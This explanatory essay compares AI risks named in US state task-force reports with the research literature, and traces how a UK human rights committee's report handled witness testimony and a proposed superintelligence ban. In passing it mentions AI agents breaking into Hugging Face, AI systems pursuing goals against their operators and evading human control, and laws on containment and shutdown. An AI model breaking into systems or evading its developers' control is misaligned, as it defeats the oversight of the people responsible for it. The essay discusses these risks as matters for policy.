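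The table compares the 18 reports with the 65 documents in the version of the repository that the researchers used. (The study's text gives 13% for weapons and cyberattacks, but no whole number of reports out of 18 makes 13%.)

| Risk | Research literature | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% (three reports) |
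| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% (one report) |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 16% (three reports) |
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% (eleven reports) |
| Fraud and scams | 40% | 44% (eight reports) |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% (nine reports) |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% (nine reports) |

State committees covered discrimination and fraud about as often as researchers did. Migineishvili and colleagues concluded that the reports gave too little attention to severe but unlikely events. That conclusion fits the first two rows better than the next two, because people can lose control over their own decisions gradually, as they let software make more of them, and data centres already use a lot of energy.

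### Testing the comparison

The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because every document in the repository was chosen because it classifies AI risks. A state report may have only a few pages on risks, alongside chapters on schools and procurement, so it will mention fewer of them.

The percentages for all 24 risks add up to an average of about 8.5 risks per document in the literature and about six per state report. As a rough adjustment, if shorter lists were the only difference, each risk would appear about 30% less often in state reports than in the literature. Conflicting goals would appear in about 34% of state reports, and weapons and cyberattacks in about 40%. The actual figures are 0% and 16%, so shorter lists explain only part of the difference.

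Chance could explain some of the rest. The researchers used a loose cut-off for significance, which about one risk in five would pass by luck, and five of the 24 passed. But the absence of conflicting goals is hard to attribute to chance. If each report had a 34% chance of mentioning the subject, the chance that all 18 would omit it is less than one in 1,000. The result for human agency is less certain, because with the same adjustment, one mention or none would happen by chance about 5% of the time.

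The matching also probably inflated the figure for unequal performance. The researcher could put one sentence under several headings, and counted a sentence about biased data leading to unequal outcomes under both discrimination and unequal performance. The repository's own coders could choose only one heading. Some of the gap between 17% and 50% may therefore come from double counting in the state reports.

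The search missed at least one relevant document, the expert report that California legislators cited in SB 53. The sample includes only an earlier California report, from 2023, on generative AI. The sample also ends in 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. State officials who had never considered that an AI system might act against its operators' intentions may well have considered it since.

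### Three reasons for an omission

A risk may be missing from a report because nobody raised it, because the drafters dropped it, or because it lay outside the body's powers or terms of reference. The state study can't separate these explanations because its researchers didn't interview state officials and recordings of the committees' discussions are not always public.

Some committees' assignments may help explain what they left out. Wisconsin's task force was about the workforce, and Oklahoma's report was a strategy for supporting state agencies. Officials deciding how an agency should use chatbots have little reason to discuss biological weapons. States' limited powers may also partly explain the omission of weapons, since national security is mainly a federal responsibility. Those limits explain the omission of conflicting goals much less well, because California has since passed a law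 that covers models that evade their developers' control.

The choice of witnesses may also explain why a report omits loss of control. Kentucky's committee noted that it had heard from government representatives and from people at Microsoft and Google, and more than half of New Jersey's outside participants came from industry. If nobody who feared loss of control testified, its absence from the report is little evidence of how members would have judged the argument. Connecticut's group heard more than 20 speakers at seven meetings, and anyone with a record of those meetings could check whether a speaker raised the subject.

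### Two professors and a human rights report

The Joint Committee on Human Rights provides a better test, because its transcripts are public and the UK Parliament can legislate on any subject its witnesses raised. On 17 December 2025, the committee questioned Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Ethan Mollick, who studies AI's effects on work and education at the Wharton business school.

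Yampolskiy said that AI companies were building something they couldn't control, and that none had published even a rigorous blog post explaining how it would control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He expected human-level AI between 2027 and 2030 and thought 90% was a reasonable probability.

Mollick was more cautious about forecasts. He said that in 2022 some of the world's best forecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and that two companies' systems then did so. He was more confident that work and education would change a great deal over the next ten years, even if AI stopped improving, because companies weren't yet using it very deeply.

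Desmond Swayne, an MP on the committee, asked the witnesses how concerned they were about superintelligence on a scale of one to ten. Yampolskiy answered 11. Mollick said he was "a four or a five", but told the members not to let his answer discourage them from listening to people who answered 11.

The committee published its report nine months later. The table shows how closely the report's position matches the two men's main points.

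| Claim or proposal | Witness | Closest match in the committee's position |
|---|---|---|
| Companies can't be trusted to regulate themselves | Both | A statutory regulator with power to impose sanctions |
| The UK should ban uncontrolled superintelligence | Yampolskiy | A ban, but on human rights grounds |
| Human-level AI is about 90% likely by 2030 | Yampolskiy | None in the summary |
| Policymakers need a fast-moving body that follows the newest models | Mollick | A single regulator, with codes of practice that are quicker to update than laws |
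| Work and education will change even if AI stops improving | Mollick | None in the summary |
| Governments should invest in uses such as AI tutors | Mollick | None in the summary |

#### How the ban survived

Yampolskiy asked the committee to declare uncontrolled superintelligence a threat to national security and ban its development. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, quotes the committee's version, which would prohibit the development and provision of very powerful AI systems that risk causing widespread and very serious harm, including systems able to evade effective human control.

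The committee justified its proposed ban by citing "very serious human rights risks" rather than national security. The ban is broader than Yampolskiy's in one respect, because it names artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean roughly human-level AI, as well as superintelligence. But it is less definite, because a public consultation would settle the precise list of banned practices. The committee didn't need Yampolskiy's forecast to propose a ban, since one can be sensible whether a dangerous system is three or thirty years away.

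The proposal on superintelligence is one of the most drastic in the report, but it is easy to miss. It appears in a passage on prohibited practices, alongside software that infers people's emotions. In its summary, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called only for a ban on "the most dangerous uses of AI". The committee's press notice, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), lists subliminal techniques and the inappropriate use of profiling or biometric data as practices that could be banned, but doesn't mention superintelligence. Someone who read only the summary and the notice would think that Yampolskiy had failed to persuade the committee.

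The ban also doesn't prove that Yampolskiy persuaded the committee. Alex Sobel, who chaired the committee when it reported, had his own plan for a ban. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support Sobel's plan, but the government said it was not the right approach. Sobel isn't listed among the members present when Yampolskiy testified, but he did attend a Joint Committee on Human Rights hearing in January 2026 with Iulian Serban of LawZero, an AI safety non-profit.

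Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that in February members also questioned the AI minister, Meta and Microsoft about existential risk. The committee could therefore have reached the same recommendation from several other sources. A proposal the chair already supports also has an advantage over one that only a witness has made.

#### What happened to jobs and tutors

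Mollick's proposal for AI tutors had no such supporter, although Lord Alton, who chaired the December hearing, asked him for American examples that might be relevant to the committee's recommendations. The summary most likely omits the proposal because it involved spending public money on tutoring software, whereas the Joint Committee on Human Rights had set out to explore what regulation might be necessary to protect human rights.

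The committee's scope is a weaker explanation for why its report leaves out job losses. The UK has ratified a UN treaty that includes the right to work, and the committee did discuss workers whom AI flags for disciplinary action. But it chose from the start to focus on privacy, discrimination and remedies, and mass unemployment doesn't fit easily under any of these.

The committee gave fairly general reasons for its focus. In its introduction, it noted that other committees were working on related fields and that many important developments had happened since it finished taking evidence. Both points are reasonable, but it didn't offer either as a reason for leaving out a particular witness's claim. In the summary, it said it had focused on "the real damage" AI may do to three rights, but it didn't explain why it chose those three over others.

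A human rights remit can cover the most extreme risks. Swayne introduced his question about superintelligence as one about the right to life. A week before the committee published its report, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, said that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity (Reuters, *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns*, 2026).

In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee used separate headings for containment and for the power to stop AI systems. Its remit differs from that of the human rights committee, and it also took evidence after the summer's incidents, whereas the human rights committee held its last hearing in February. The difference in headings could come from the remit, the timing or both.

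Superintelligence, at least, appears in the transcript and in the report's recommendations but not in the summary. Migineishvili and colleagues counted any mention in a report, so their method would have found it, though a study that used only summaries would have missed it.

### Does "risk" assume too much?

Anyone who looks for risks missing from a report assumes that the report should list risks. Margot Kaminski, a law professor, argued against this assumption in 2023, according to a summary by Migineishvili and colleagues. Governments that regulate by risk try to anticipate a technology's harms and make sure it is safe and effective. Kaminski argues that this approach sounds neutral but assumes people will adopt the technology, and that it can obscure harms that are hard to measure and exclude risks that marginalised groups face.

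The state reports hardly mention slowing down or refusing AI adoption. New Jersey's task force wrote that "the learning curve is too steep to allow delay". When committees discussed biased algorithms, they tended to recommend assessing the model's risks. An assessment helps if the model has a flaw that engineers can fix, but much less if a police force's records reflect decades of unequal treatment and no better data exists. In that case, the sensible decision may be not to use a model at all.

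Kaminski's point about measurement fits the evidence less well. Deaths from an AI-assisted weapon would be easier to count than most harms, but only three reports mentioned weapons or cyberattacks. Lack of transparency is hard to quantify, but half the reports mentioned it. Half also mentioned systems that work worse for some groups than for others, which is the kind of harm Kaminski worries about. Loss of human agency supports her point best, because it is hard to measure and appeared in only one report.

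In defense of the reports, legislators need categories they can compare, because they have limited time and money and can't write a separate law for every use of AI. The human rights committee wants light rules for AI used in shopping and planning social events, and prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. Without comparing risks, a regulator would have to treat an app that plans parties the same way as a system that predicts crime.

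The committee's highest risk level is a ban, which also shows that lawmakers can sort AI by risk without assuming that people must adopt it. Requiring prior approval partly follows the precautionary principle, which Migineishvili and colleagues suggest as an alternative. Under that principle, the people who promote a technology must justify it before it spreads, instead of leaving others to manage the harms afterwards.

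The reply is therefore a good defence of risk headings, but not of the way most states used them. Comparing risks doesn't show whether a use of AI is worth having. To judge that, a committee needs equally careful evidence about benefits, and the state reports often treated what AI can do as if it were a benefit. Migineishvili and colleagues give the example of software for managing wildfires and forests. It may help people understand conditions across a large area, but offers little to field workers who already know the terrain. A committee that heard only from the software's developer would probably record a benefit, and would have to ask the field workers to find out how little it helps them.
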